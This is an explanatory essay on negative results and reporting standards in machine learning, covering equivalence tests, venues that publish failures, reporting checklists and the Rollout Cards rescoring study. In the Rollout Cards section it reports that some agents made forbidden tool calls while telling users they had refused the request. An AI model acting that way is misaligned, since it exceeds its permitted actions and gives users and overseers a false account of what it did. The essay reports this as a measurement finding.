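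*Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), a position paper in favour of publishing failures, defines a negative result as a failure to reject the usual null hypothesis. That definition is too broad, because a study with three runs per method will often fail to reject the null hypothesis even if the method works. Anyone could therefore produce negative results by running tiny experiments. According to Krishnamachari's *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a non-significant p-value may mean that two methods perform equally well or that the study was too small to tell them apart.

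Suppose a new way of filtering training data takes so much extra computing that a team would adopt it only if it raised scores on a mathematics test by at least 2 points. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs. Here are three possible studies.

| Runs per method | Observed gain | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | −3.0 to 3.8 | 0.76 | No effect detected |
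| 20 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | 0.40 | No effect large enough to matter |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.005 | An effect, but too small to matter |

With three runs, the filter might still add 3.8 points, so the team has learned very little. With 20 runs and the same observed gain, the team can drop the filter, because the interval excludes a gain of 2 points. With 100 runs, the gain is statistically significant, but the team should still drop the filter.

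Researchers can make this judgement formally with an equivalence test. They choose a margin, here 2 points, and test two null hypotheses, that the new method is at least 2 points better and that it is at least 2 points worse. If they reject both, they have evidence that any difference is smaller than the margin. In the study with 20 runs, the standard error is 0.47 points. The observed gain is 3.4 standard errors below +2 and 5.1 above −2, and both p-values are under 0.001. In the study with three runs, the gain is only 1.3 standard errors below +2 (p = 0.13), so a worthwhile gain remains possible.

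Krishnamachari recommends checking whether the whole 95% interval lies inside the margin. This is a little stricter than an equivalence test at the 0.05 threshold, which corresponds to a 90% interval. With either method, researchers must set the margin before they see the data. Otherwise the team with 20 runs could choose a margin of 1.5 points because its interval stops at 1.4.

The interval covers only chance variation between runs, not the possibility that the researchers set the method up badly. Bad setups are common in machine learning, where one poor choice of learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) can make a good method fail. An informative report therefore gives the range of settings tried and limits its conclusion to that range. "No gain of 2 points at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, after 20 attempts" is more useful to the next researcher than "the filter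 does not work", which overstates the result. It also helps to show that the same setup can detect an improvement already known to be real.

### Where researchers can publish failures

Several software engineering conferences have a track for replications and negative results, known as RENE. The 2026 *Call For Papers* for SANER, a conference on analysing and re-engineering software, allows up to ten pages for a new negative result but excludes results caused mainly by low statistical power. The *Call for Papers* for ICPC, a conference on how people understand programs, also invites researchers who developed a successful method to describe their earlier failed attempts, which selective reporting hides. ISSRE, a software reliability conference, set up its own track in 2026, according to its *Call for Papers*.

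The tracks can be very small. SANER's *Call for Participation* lists four RENE papers in 2026, compared with 47 in the main research track, and some of the four may be reproducibility studies. A journal special issue, announced in AUSE's *Call for papers, Special Issue for the RENE@SANER Track 2026*, gives the track somewhat more standing.

Some tracks also introduce a new bias. The *Call for Papers* for EASE, another software engineering conference, excludes papers that only report reproducing earlier results. This saves space, but it makes a failed replication easier to publish than a successful one. Anyone who later counts the published replications will underestimate how often results replicate.

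Machine-learning researchers have relied more on workshops. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" met in April 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICBINB's *[CFP] ICLR 2026 Workshop* asked for papers of two or four pages, let authors opt out of archiving, and offered an award for the most surprising negative result. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) scheduled its seventh meeting for October 2026. Its organisers want reports of failed ideas that practitioners would think reasonable to try, preferably with an explanation of the failure, and of simple baselines that do suspiciously well. In 2026 they invited authors to nominate the paper that had reported the original positive result, so that both papers could be discussed together.

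Seven meetings suggest steady interest, but it is less clear how many papers these workshops attract. A four-page paper has little room for the tuning details that make a negative result convincing, unless authors put them in an appendix.

NeurIPS (2026) went further and added "Negative Results" as a type of paper in its main track, with a high bar for significance and originality. One of its two examples is a proof that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The other showed that the usual explanations for why models perform well on new data did not work for neural networks. Both are well-known papers about fundamental questions, so a careful study showing that a plausible training trick gains nothing would probably still end up in a workshop. In 2026 the conference also began treating the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an established venue for reproducibility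 studies, as an official track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment.

### Do language models make failures worth publishing?

Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that hiding failures used to be rational because finding someone else's failed attempt could take longer than repeating it. A language model can now search thousands of reports in many languages. Lee adds that models trained mostly on successes may overestimate how often experiments work, and may for the same reason be bad at spotting flaws when used as peer reviewers.

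The point about searching is good. The other two claims have much less support, as Lee acknowledges. In one study Lee cites, Toniato and co-authors improved a model's predictions of chemical reactions by including failed reactions in its training data. But the record of a failed reaction is fairly well defined, unlike a student's account of a network that would not train.

Lee proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, with and without records of related failures. This test would be inexpensive and useful, provided the researchers choose trials whose results appeared after the models were trained, since the models may have memorized earlier results.

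The main drawback of publishing negative results is the extra reviewing. By Lee's figures, ICLR received nearly 20,000 submissions for 2026 and 75,800 reviews, or about four per paper. If researchers submitted one negative result for every five ordinary papers, the conference would need about 15,000 more reviews. Pangram Labs, a detection company, flagged 21% of the existing reviews as entirely AI-generated, which suggests that many reviewers are already short of time. NeurIPS is under similar pressure, with 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

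Publishing failures from badly run experiments could also do harm. Suppose 20% of the ideas in some area work, and researchers test them at the usual 0.05 threshold. If an idea fails a test with a power of 0.90, the chance that it works drops to about 3%. If it fails a test with a power of 0.30, the chance drops only to about 16%. The second failure is very weak evidence against the idea, but a researcher, or a language model searching the literature, might treat it as a reason to abandon the idea.

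Lee accepts that many careless reports might be worse than the current underreporting of failures, and suggests sorting failures into three groups: flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which. Sorting would take the most work, because someone has to check the statistical power and the tuning, and authors seldom describe their own experiments as flawed. Papers written by AI agents would add to this work.

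Lee's argument is therefore a better case for depositing searchable records of failed runs than for writing a paper about each one. Reviewers could then assess only the failures that rule something out. Lee points out that researchers' incentive to deposit the records would still depend partly on whether hiring committees gave them credit for it.

### What a full report contains

A paper about a successful method should also include the failures that came before it. To judge a comparison, readers need to know:

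- how many runs the researchers did, with which seeds, and what they counted as one run
- which settings they searched, and how many they tried for each method, including the baselines
- which runs they excluded, and why
- the results for every outcome they measured

Measurements from the same run are not independent, so in Krishnamachari's example a million data packets from one network simulation count as one result.

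Papers often report tuning poorly. *REFORMS*, a project on reporting standards, cites a study by Dodge and co-authors of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, in which 74% gave at least some of the best settings but no more than about 10% gave details of the search. A reader who knows only the winning settings cannot tell whether the authors tried 40 settings for their own method and three for the baseline.

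Full reporting can make a result look stronger. Krishnamachari compares running a computer's jobs first come, first served with always running the job that has the least work left. A weak paper might report that the second method cuts the average delay by 60%. The full report covers 30 seeds at each of four workloads and gives reductions of 63% to 92%. It also shows that most of the time saved comes under heavy load, and that the advantage shrinks when jobs vary less in size.

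### Three sets of reporting standards

NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission. In its guidance on error bars, reproduced in *ARA* (2026), NeurIPS asks authors to state which source of variation the bars cover and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. It also asks them to disclose on the checklist whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed attempts. The answer can reveal that unreported runs exist.

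AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers agreed on for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine. The ACM SIGSOFT Empirical Standards cover software engineering and have a separate list for each research method, such as experiments with people or analysis of project records.

| | NeurIPS checklist | REFORMS | SIGSOFT Empirical Standards |
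|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Machine-learning papers | Scientific studies that use machine learning | Software engineering studies |
| Form | Yes, no or not applicable | 32 items | Essential, desirable and extraordinary qualities |
| Particular strength | Every author must complete it | Detailed questions about data and leakage | Fits the research method, and warns reviewers against invalid criticisms |

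NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist, but authors can answer "no" to the checklist's questions. The instructions, reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), give "too computationally expensive" as an acceptable reason for omitting error bars. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. This encourages honesty, but it also lets a paper comply fully while reporting a single run.

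The SIGSOFT standards are the best fit for an experiment with programmers. REFORMS is better for a hospital study that predicts which patients will return, because it covers missing data and whether the patients represent the population of interest. The NeurIPS checklist is a reasonable start for a new training method, but authors should also report how many settings they tried for each baseline.

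### Whether checklists change what authors do

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers for accepted papers with the earlier study's hand check, by Dodge, Smith and co-authors, of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Authors who completed the checklist reported eight of ten items more often. After that initial rise, the answers barely changed from one conference to the next.

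The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because it sets authors' own claims against someone else's reading of the papers. For NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of authors said their code was available at submission, but reviewers' checks put the figure at 27.7%, so more than a quarter of the "yes" answers were doubtful. Promises can be even less reliable. *REFORMS* cites a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, in which 93% did not.

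Magnusson and colleagues found another sign that some authors filled in the form carelessly. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, but those with "yes" to every question were accepted less often than this trend predicts. The researchers suspect that some of these authors ticked everything just to get through the form.

It is also unclear how much checklists help reviewers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 said the answers were useful for evaluating the paper. At two language-processing conferences in 2021, 77% found them at least somewhat useful, but those reviewers chose from a different set of options.

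Checklists probably prompt some authors to add information, but this evidence cannot separate their effect from other changes in the field since 2018. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process. It could ask a randomly chosen half of its authors to list every excluded run, then have people read the papers to see whether reporting had improved.

### The same runs under different scoring rules

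Even a complete list of scores can mislead readers who do not know how the scores were calculated. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) rescored existing outputs from AI agents and language models under different rules, so any change in the scores came from the rules.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | Counting any above-median entry, or only gold medals | Success rate of 34.2% or 13.3% |
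| τ-bench (tasks that require software tools) | Checking the final database, or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 points; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed places |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Grading by fixed rules, or by a language model | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Counting missing answers as failures, or leaving them out | Gap between two agents of 15.6 or 13.3 points |
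| GPQA (science questions) | How the program extracted answers | 1.0 point |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Which program ran the test | 0.6 points |

The change on MLE-bench is the largest but the least worrying, because winning a gold medal is obviously harder than beating half the field. The τ-bench result matters more because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent completed the task, yet a different model scores higher under each. The two models date from 2024, but the same ambiguity could affect newer ones.

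On SWE-bench Verified, one agent submitted no answer for 50 of the 500 problems and the other for only four. Excluding missing answers from the score helps the agent that leaves more problems unanswered. An agent that attempted only ten problems and solved nine would score 90%. Counting missing answers as failures is fairer for someone who wants the problems solved, unless the testing software crashed through no fault of the agent.

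Masters and colleagues also examined 50 widely used programs for testing and training agents. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, is a partial exception because it alerts users to errors by default.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each score. A rollout is the record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's actions and what happened after each. The card contains these records, the scoring rule, and a list of what the score leaves out. Other researchers can then study new questions without running the agents again. For example, Masters and colleagues reanalysed 4,855 agent responses that had been scored as safe in an earlier benchmark based on their text. In 1,002 of them (21%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, usually while telling the user that it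 refused the request.

Rollout cards do not prevent selective reporting, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge. A team could run an agent ten times and publish a perfect card for the best run. The card would need to come with a count of all the runs, ideally from a log the team cannot edit.

### One table, rewritten

Suppose a paper reports this result for a new training method:

| | School mathematics |
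|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0 |
| New method | **73.1** |

The new method seems to gain 3.1 points. According to the full report of the same experiment, the team chose the settings on separate validation data and had decided beforehand that only a gain of at least 2 points in school mathematics would justify the extra computing.

| | Baseline | New method | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
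| Learning rates searched | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000001 to 0.001 | |
| Settings tried | 4 | 40 | |
| Seeds of completed runs | 1–10 | 1–8, 10, 11 | |
| Runs excluded | None | Seed 9 (crashed) | |
| School mathematics, every run | 68.3, 68.9, 69.1, 69.6, 69.8, 70.0, 70.4, 70.9, 71.2, 71.8 | 68.7, 69.0, 69.4, 70.2, 70.5, 70.8, 70.9, 71.5, 71.9, 73.1 | |
| School mathematics, average | 70.0 | 70.6 | +0.6 (−0.6 to 1.8) |
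| Competition mathematics, average | 41.2 | 42.1 | +0.9 (−0.8 to 2.6) |
| Science questions, average | 63.5 | 62.1 | −1.4 (−2.6 to −0.2) |

The short table compared the new method's best run with the baseline's average. The average gain was only 0.6 points, and the interval excluded a gain of 2. The new method also did worse on science questions, but the difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three outcomes. The team had tried ten times as many settings for the new method, which would normally favour it, so even 0.6 points may overstate the gain.
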